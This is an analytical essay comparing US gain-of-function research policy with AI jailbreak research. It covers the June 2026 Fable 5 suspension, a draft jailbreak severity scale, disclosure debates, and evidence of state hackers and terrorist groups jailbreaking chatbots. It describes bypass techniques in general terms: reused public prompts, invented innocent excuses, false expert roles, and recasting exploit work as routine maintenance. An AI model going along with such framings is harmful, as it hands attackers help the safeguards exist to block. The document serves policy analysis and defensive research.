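The COVID-19 pandemic and US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan led to demands for stricter rules. A policy announced in May 2024 merged the oversight systems for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, and required special review for more studies. It was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy did not directly regulate privately funded research, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that it asked institutions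 receiving federal life-science money to apply similar oversight to their privately funded projects. In an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science, but wanted Congress to extend it to privately funded research and the government to set rules for AI tools that could help design dangerous microbes.

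The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home in the meantime. The order also told them to end federal funding for such research abroad in countries of concern or with weak oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules. Two days after the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work. In July, 40 organisations led by the American Society for Microbiology objected in a letter to the suspension of dozens of grants (ASM, 2025). The replacement policy came more than ten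 months after the 120-day deadline.

### What the 2026 policy covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one is based on the possible consequences of an experiment with any biological agent.

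| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after review by an independent body |
| Life-science research involving foreign countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other foreign research that could pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |
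| Purely computational research | Not prohibited, unless it involves one of the foreign parties "of concern" |

The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the protection that immunity or medicines give, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Research that only "could potentially" have such an outcome goes to the new review body, whose task is to make sure it stays outside the ban. "Potentially" here means that experts would expect a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome.

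Scientists have to keep checking their work after they receive funding. Anyone whose project may have crossed into restricted research must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy covers publication in much less detail. It does not ban any paper or require government approval before publication. Journals "should consider" special reviews for risky manuscripts, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Two provisions are firmer. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and the plan that a reviewed project must follow can include limits on sharing information or a warning to the publisher before submission. The policy's definition of serious harm also mentions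 information hazards, but it doesn't explain how a reviewer should recognise one.

The policy treats designing a pathogen with AI differently from making one. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but a proposal to create that agent in a laboratory falls under the same rules as any other experiment. The White House will also set up a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. The policy does not mention chatbots, safeguards or jailbreaks.

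### Supporters and critics

The policy's supporters think some experiments are too dangerous to fund, whatever researchers might learn from them. Bhattacharya (2026), writing as NIH director, makes this case in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* and calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The HHS statement adds that taxpayers should never have to fund such risks, at home or abroad. In a newspaper article, Bhattacharya also argued that agencies would no longer judge their own projects, since an independent body would review the doubtful cases. This addresses a weakness in the 2017 framework, under which the funder controlled which projects the panel saw.

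Many infectious disease specialists object that the ban could leave the country less able to respond to an outbreak. ASM (2026) calls the boundary between banned and reviewable research ambiguous, while the penalties for misjudging it are high. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better laboratories would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result.

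The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours strict rules and had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, has doubts about the new policy's wording. He said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). One reason may be a footnote under which the benefits of some research for developing medical countermeasures should be weighed against its risks, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban.

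The projects already on hold suggest that the critics have a point. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that the NIH had paused 40 projects, about half of them involving tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, adds that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency issues its own rules.

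Other critics complain that the debate neglects publication. Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter rules, accuses the microbiology society of avoiding the question of whether hostile states learn from papers how to make weapons. Its polemical post, *More ASM propaganda*, points out that the society is itself a large scientific publisher. The post gives no evidence that a state has used a paper in this way, but it is right that a funding ban does nothing about results already public.

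### Roberts's comparison, and the software alternative

Aaron Roberts came to AI governance from bioethics and global health policy. During a course in 2024, he noticed that people who red-team AI models, like people who alter viruses, deliberately bring out dangerous behaviour to prevent it. In *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, Roberts observed that virologists worked under heavy regulation, while red-teaming had received "nothing but positive regard and encouragement", even from regulators. He wondered whether the resemblance was superficial or whether AI researchers could learn from virology.

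Gain-of-function research is more regulated than AI red-teaming, but the difference is smaller than it looks. The Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that no overarching federal law governed laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, and that federal policy generally left out privately funded research. Many of the rules were conditions attached to grants. AI red-teamers face restrictions too, mostly in developers' terms of use, and the export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government may react forcefully to a jailbreak. But Roberts is right that red-teamers generally don't need an outside body's permission to start a project or publish the results.

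The main alternative is to compare jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave do when they propose coordinated disclosure. On this view, a jailbreak is a product flaw that the finder did not create and the company can address, and keeping quiet about it leaves customers exposed. Treating the finder like a gain-of-function researcher would then discourage people from helping companies find flaws.

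Looking for flaws describes most jailbreak research better than the comparison with virology does, but red-teaming covers more than that. OpenAI deliberately made a gpt-oss model more dangerous by training it for misuse, which is much closer to what Fouchier and Kawaoka did. Researchers who train a model to write jailbreaks, as Limbach and colleagues did, also create something that can do harm if it gets out.

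In an online discussion, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, the original poster suggested reserving the term for giving AI systems abilities that no sane person would want them to have. One commenter replied that biologists worry about particular functions, such as the ability to spread, and that AI researchers would have to name the functions they consider dangerous. Another thought that every new technology is gain-of-function research on matter, so the only useful question is how dangerous the new function is. By that test, a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear should be treated differently from one that helps someone design a weapon, even if researchers used the same method for both.

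### Creating a danger and letting it out

Fouchier's virus did not exist until his team made it, and it could not have escaped from their laboratory if they hadn't. A jailbreak usually gives access to something the model could already do, and the weakness it exploits remains in the model whether or not anyone reports it. A ban on jailbreak research would therefore leave the models just as vulnerable.

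The distinction is less clear for the finished prompt. Barton-Cooper's accidental jailbreak was a new combination of public techniques, much as Fouchier's virus combined mutations that already existed separately in nature. A researcher who refines a jailbreak until it works reliably has revealed a weakness and also made a tool for exploiting it. People who defend jailbreak research by saying it only reveals existing weaknesses are mostly right about discovering a jailbreak, but less so about refining it.

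The two fields differ most in their risk of accidents. A laboratory worker who catches an altered virus can infect other people without knowing it, and the outbreak may continue after the laboratory has closed. A leaked prompt spreads only when people pass it on. Many people may do so, and nobody can recall it, but each harmful use requires someone who wants to misuse it. Tests of AI agents carry some risk of direct accidents, because an agent with access to real computer systems could damage them, but testers can reduce that risk by withholding access. The fear of an accidental pandemic, which led to the funding pause of 2014, is therefore little reason to restrict ordinary jailbreak research.

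Jailbreaks, however, take much less skill to use. To misuse the bird flu papers, someone would have needed a suitable laboratory, training in virology and the right materials, while almost anyone can paste a jailbreak prompt into a chatbot. A careless publication can therefore put a jailbreak in the hands of far more people than could use a virology paper, though the worst they could do with it is usually much less serious.

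Someone who gets advice on biological weapons from a jailbreak faces the same practical obstacles as the reader of a virology paper, including getting hold of DNA. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders, check their customers and report suspicious requests. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy but warns that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and it won't be in full force until October 2027.

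DNA screening makes a leaked jailbreak for biology less dangerous. In June 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory, which suggests they think their own safeguards are not enough. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports their warning that a lack of knowledge has kept biological weapons out of most people's reach, and that AI may weaken this barrier. An attacker who uses a jailbreak for hacking usually faces no comparable checkpoint after the model has answered, because they already own a computer.

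### Remedies and benefits

The speed of a remedy affects how useful temporary secrecy is. Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak for every user within weeks, whereas a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop at best and must then be given to people around the world. In 2012, no one was close to making humans immune to bird flu, so there was no obvious date on which the details would become safe to publish. Open-weight models are closer to this biological case than to Fable 5, since no repair reaches the copies already in use.

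Biologists can also use coordinated disclosure when the weakness is in a product. Microsoft says its researchers found a flaw in the systems that DNA suppliers use for screening. Experts called it the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity, a security term for a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. A team from several sectors then worked privately for two years to investigate and address it. This looks much more like a response to a software vulnerability than like the bird flu dispute. Whether a weakness has an owner who can repair it seems to matter more than whether it is in biology or AI. The two years also show that a repair can take a long time when many organisations must cooperate.

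The benefits of gain-of-function research are harder to demonstrate. Knowing which mutations help bird flu spread is useful if someone samples the right viruses, recognises the mutations and persuades a government to act before an outbreak. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a medical centre in California, argues that researchers must keep studying the most threatening pathogens so that hospitals can prevent infections before they have to control them. That is plausible, but a critic can accept it and still doubt that scientists need to make those pathogens more dangerous.

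A jailbreak report has a more direct use than a gain-of-function result, even if it stays private, because the developer can use the attack to test a fix. In virology, the experiment itself may be the most dangerous step, so the dispute has moved from what scientists publish to which experiments they do. Most jailbreak research is fairly safe to carry out, and the main risk comes from sharing the results.

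### Which lessons carry over

The US government can influence virology through grants because the work is expensive. Jailbreaking often requires only a subscription and some patience, and most of the people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 were amateurs. A funding ban would therefore stop some university researchers, who are among the people most likely to report what they find, and hardly affect anyone else. A voluntary pause would probably also fail with so many amateurs involved. The flu researchers could agree on one because few laboratories did this work and their leaders knew one another.

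Rules on conduct are more useful for the small part of AI research that creates a new danger. A company that trains a model for misuse can keep it on secure computers and limit access to it, much as a laboratory contains a virus. In August 2026 the NIH proposed biosafety rules that would cover all biohazards while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work (NIH (2026)). AI developers could similarly reserve their strictest precautions for models trained to cause harm, without restricting routine chatbot tests.

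Independent review is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Bhattacharya's complaint about funders who judge their own projects applies equally to developers who grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Researchers have a similar conflict of interest when they decide whether their own paper is safe to publish. An outside reviewer would help in both cases if the review was quick. The new US body's target is 90 days per project, which would be very slow for a jailbreak that still works, although the policy allows urgent reviews within 30 days.

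Biology also has a sensible rule that researchers must stop and report when a project becomes dangerous, even if nobody predicted the danger. Gronvall's objection that scientists can't predict their results applies to Barton-Cooper's safety tool, which no review at the start of the project would have recognised as a jailbreak. AI laboratories could adopt the same rule for code and datasets. A researcher who finds that a tool works as a universal jailbreak would then keep it private and tell the affected developers before doing anything else.

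The tuberculosis projects show the risk of an overly broad rule. A ban on research that "could help people misuse AI" would cover most tests of safeguards, and cautious universities might stop running them. A workable rule would have to specify which outcomes it is meant to prevent, such as a working universal jailbreak for weapons, and how likely they must be for the rule to apply.

People who want to publish jailbreak papers without the prompts can learn from the failed redaction of 2012. The advisory board promised the missing details to authorised researchers before anyone had decided who would authorise them or how. MLCommons and Barton-Cooper have at least named some people who can ask for their material. If university researchers can't get it too, journals and conferences will be pressed to print everything, as *Science* and *Nature* were.

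Some biosecurity experts also want to avoid revealing where defences are weakest. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. MLCommons had a similar reason for not publishing how each model performed on each kind of harm. But uncertainty protects DNA suppliers better than it protects chatbots, because testing suppliers means placing orders, waiting, and risking a report to the police.

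## How dangerous a single jailbreak is

The three positions on publication depend partly on different estimates of how much one technique adds to what an attacker can already do. Supporters of openness tend to think it adds very little, while supporters of restriction think an occasional one adds a lot. Supporters of private reporting need to estimate this for each report, because it affects how quickly the developer has to act and how long the finder should keep the technique private.

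People can disagree enormously about how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models went offline for nearly three weeks because of such a disagreement.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute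 developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. CNAS says several companies jailbroke the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

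Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

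The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

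On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means something reaches people who should not have it. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks and to tell the government about malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

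The government's change of mind doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials may have decided that the new classifier removed a serious risk, or that the risk was smaller than they first thought.

### Three accounts of the same jailbreak

Amazon has said the least. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

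David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the government's account in a post on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had presented Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, and he found it hard to see how a jailbreak that made such a weapon usable could not be serious (New Kerala (2026)).

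The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not find out what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Actual use by such a group would matter more than any estimate of the jailbreak's potential, but nobody has published evidence of it.

Anthropic's account is the most detailed. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it named as tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is considerably less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the technique had unblocked only routine defensive work.

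Anthropic is an interested party, because it wanted its product back on sale and was answering an accusation that it had put that product ahead of safety. It did not publish the report or the tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That supports its general claims about the safeguards, but doesn't show whether weaker models could match the results.

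The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, who read the report at Anthropic's request. She said the company was not paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her firm, Luta Security, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an openly security-related request but co-operated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass.

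About 100 security professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls. They wrote that the models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). The signatories know what other models can do, so the letter is useful evidence about the alternatives an attacker has. It is much weaker evidence about this jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report when they signed.

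The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the results Amazon obtained, which gave an attacker nothing new if weaker models can produce them. The government seems to have judged it by the capability of the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other models on the market were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the bar set by Mythos. On that view, a jailbreak that had so far produced only simple results could still lead to much worse ones.

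Someone could settle much of this by applying Amazon's technique to code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found those flaws, the government was right to worry, and if it refused or failed, Anthropic's description was fair. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes only the comparison on Amazon's original tasks.

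### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic and its partners drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It covers only hacking, and Anthropic calls it an early draft. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
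| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public, or very easy to find |

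The grader adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to a news report on the draft (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

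The calculated level is a minimum, so a grader may raise it but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a quick fix, a dangerous combination with another unfixed weakness, or a single output that is serious in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. This partly answers an objection from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who warn that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects. A narrow technique loses points for breadth, but the grader can raise its level if what it unblocks is bad enough.

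The other rule is that a jailbreak with zero capability gain scores CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. This follows from the scale's purpose, because an attacker who gains nothing from a jailbreak isn't helped by its convenience. But the rule also makes the difference between no gain and a slight gain very important, since a jailbreak with a slight gain can still collect points on the other three axes.

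The Fable 5 jailbreak falls on this line. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unblocked, as Anthropic maintains, the grader would stop at the first axis and record CJS-0. If the technique gave even limited access to the abilities that made Mythos special, the grader would have to continue. The scale makes the disagreement clearer, but it could not have settled which side was right about the facts.

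### The same behaviour at different dates

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. The company imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw, and grades the jailbreak at different points in time.

In the 2021 versions of the example, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's capability gain is above zero and the grader goes on to score breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. In the present-day version, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the grader stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0.

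A severity rating is therefore accurate only for the date it was made. It can become outdated quickly, since Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. A lower rating also doesn't mean that people are safer. If a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can do, so its rating drops even though attackers as a group are better equipped. Developers can use the rating to judge whether blocking the jailbreak would still make a difference, but not to judge how much danger the world is in.

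Log4Shell is easy to find today because people have known about it for years, but a model that worked it out from the code alone might also find flaws that nobody knows about. A grader who looks only at the answer can't tell whether the model recognised the flaw or worked it out. Amazon's researchers partly solved this problem by planting new flaws, which no model could have recognised from public reports. Testing the jailbroken model on known flaws would have revealed much less about what it could do with unfamiliar code.

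### How publication changes the score

Discoverability depends on what the finder does with the jailbreak. If a researcher finds one after months of specialist work and reports it to the developer in confidence, it scores zero for discoverability. If the researcher then publishes the whole technique, it gets the full score. The total rises, and may put the jailbreak in a higher band, even though the model, capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization are unchanged. Publishing only a general description would presumably have a smaller effect, depending on how much work it saved the next person.

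Publishing a jailbreak doesn't change its score if the capability gain is zero, as with one that extracts a tutorial exercise from a chatbot. This is consistent with the case for openness about jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new. When a jailbreak does add capability, disclosing the technique makes the problem more severe by the scale's definition, which fits the case for restriction. The scale doesn't count the benefits of publication, so a higher score alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

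A secret jailbreak may get a low danger rating mainly because it is secret, and its finder might wrongly cite that rating as evidence that publishing would do little harm. The relevant rating for deciding whether to publish is the one the jailbreak would have once everyone could read about it. A careful grader would therefore give two ratings, one for the present situation and one for full disclosure. The difference between them would show how much secrecy reduces the danger.

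The discoverability axis also means that a developer that binds finders to silence can report lower severity than one that lets them publish, even when the two jailbreaks are equally powerful. The lower score is justified only while the technique stays secret. Someone else may find it independently, as happened with an approach much like Barton-Cooper's accidental jailbreak, and the developer and original finder might not know. The developer could then still score discoverability at zero even though attackers have the technique.

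### Whether jailbroken answers are good enough to use

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if the model's answers are correct. Some of the techniques in Anthropic's classifier research made the model much less capable. An attacker who used one of these would get past the safeguards but might get worse answers than an older, freely available model would give.

Answers can also mix usable detail with mistakes, as the biologist who reviewed the results of Barton-Cooper's jailbreak found. The novices who would benefit most from a jailbreak often can't recognise the wrong steps that a biologist would.

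The CJS scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if the model's answers are unreliable, because the attacker then has to judge which ones are right. If a jailbroken model lists 20 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs enough expertise to tell which two. The reduction should be smaller where a program can check the answers. An attacker can often run code to see whether it works, and an AI agent can repeat this many times without supervision. Someone following instructions for a biological experiment may not notice a mistake until much later, after using up time and materials. The same error rate therefore probably protects better against biological misuse than against hacking.

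Jailbroken models make up some of their answers. Cullen's 2025 CERT/CC advisory on two jailbreaks that worked on models from more than one company includes a statement from DeepSeek about an example in which its model had apparently revealed its internal settings and hidden instructions. DeepSeek said these were hallucinations. That is plausible, since language models readily make up such details, but DeepSeek also has an interest in saying so, and outsiders who don't know the real instructions can't check.

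Even an accurate answer may show no gain if it came from Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over Fable 5's blocked requests. Graders would need the developer's records to tell which model answered.

### Developers as judges of their own flaws

Developers thus hold much of the evidence needed to grade a jailbreak and have a financial interest in the grade. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes Anthropic's four criteria but warns that a scale owned by the companies being assessed will lack credibility. It favors handing the scale to a body with wider membership and considers OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, the most natural choice. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The post's author discloses being a founding member of that project and so also has an interest in the recommendation, though Anthropic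 and several government agencies are also represented among the founders.

The post's technical criticism draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's scale. For years US agencies set their repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores. The post cites research finding that choosing what to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because severity doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that includes such factors.

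Anthropic's scale could have the same weakness. None of its four axes measures whether criminals are already using the jailbreak, although Anthropic says it would respond at once to one that was causing devastating damage to power grids or banks. The scale also doesn't account for where a customer has installed the model. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber expects that customers will have to adjust for this themselves, and doubts that most will.

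CNAS published a competing proposal four days before the controls ended. It would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess jailbreaks on four axes. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Depth is a useful addition because a technique that fails after the first answer is little help in an attack that takes dozens of steps.

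The more important difference is that officials would do the testing under the CNAS plan. They would reproduce the reported attack and its variants, then try them on models from across the industry. With the plan in place, they could have checked whether weaker models matched Fable 5's results instead of choosing between Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply. The plan also scales the response to the risk, from a simple repair, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to complete withdrawal.

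Government graders would not necessarily be neutral. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused contract terms for military use of its models, and Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. But a government that imposes restrictions without publishing its reasons is as hard to check as a company that grades its own product. An outside expert with access to the full report and several models could check either one, and publish the grade and the reasoning without revealing the technique.

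## Whether attackers use published techniques

People who want to restrict jailbreak research usually fear that someone will publish a technique, a criminal will copy it, and a model will then give help that does real damage. This fear combines three separate claims: attackers use jailbreaks, they get some of them from open publication, and publication makes the harm worse. The first claim is much easier to prove than the second, because developers can read what an attacker typed into a chatbot, but the conversation seldom shows where the attacker learned the technique.

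### Copied prompts and invented excuses

In the clearest case of attackers copying published jailbreaks, the jailbreaks failed. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), by Google's threat intelligence team, examined how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used the company's chatbot, Gemini. The hacking groups came from more than 20 countries. In a handful of cases, hackers pasted in a publicly available jailbreak prompt and changed only the final instruction, for example to ask for ransomware. Gemini refused. One group used a public prompt with some coding tasks and got a short conversion script, but not the follow-up it wanted. It then used a different public prompt to ask for a tool that floods websites with traffic, and abandoned the session when Gemini refused again.

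Most of the activity involved no jailbreak. The hackers mainly used Gemini to do research, fix code and translate text. Some reworded or resent refused requests, also without success.

Google has an interest in reporting that its safeguards held, and its team could study only the groups it already tracked. Investigators are also more likely to recognise a famous prompt than a private one that resembles an ordinary conversation. The report may therefore exaggerate both how much attackers relied on public jailbreaks and how often those jailbreaks failed. But Stevens also writes, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, that the prompts circulating in the early years were largely unverified and often didn't work.

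Later in 2025, some state-backed hackers did get past Gemini's refusals, using excuses they seem to have made up. Google's *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools* (2025) describes a hacker linked to China who asked about weaknesses in a system that was already compromised. Gemini declined to give details, but it provided useful information after the hacker offered an innocent reason for asking. According to Google, the hacker appeared to learn from this exchange and then used the same excuse in requests about phishing and exploiting other software. An Iranian group used several similar excuses while developing malware. Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved and strengthened its safeguards, but it noted that the first hacker's questions would have been harmless if the excuse had been true.

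A false excuse counts as a jailbreak if it gets help that safeguards were meant to block, but people can think of one without reading a research paper or visiting a jailbreaking forum. The Chinese hacker may have read about the trick beforehand, although the sequence of messages looks more like trial and error.

Hackers were still using the same approach in 2026. Google's *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* (2026) reports that hackers researching software flaws often gave Gemini a false expert role, which the company calls a simple form of prompt injection. Some also experimented with a public plug-in for Claude containing more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases. Publishing the plug-in may well have helped these hackers, but by making a model better at finding flaws rather than by getting past its refusals.

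The same report describes criminals who planned a large attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw, based on the style of the attack code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The code alone can't show whether the criminals needed a jailbreak or, if they did, where they found it.

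Tracing a technique to its source may become harder still. Google's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (November 2026) says attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to systems in which several AI agents work autonomously. If an agent writes and revises its own prompts, they may not resemble anything a person has published.

### Terrorists who learn from one another

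The most detailed evidence of terrorists learning to jailbreak models comes from Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge. For *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* (July 2026), she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. They said both of the group's main factions had used leading chatbots to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosives.

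HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises accounts from former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State (ISIS), who described foreign operatives coming to its camps between 2023 and 2025 to train members. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers provided laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak models. They could also help later if a model refused a request. The rival faction received its training through other jihadist contacts.

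According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to send their questions to commanders or these teams. The teams also managed paid subscriptions on several platforms and switched accounts if a company blocked one.

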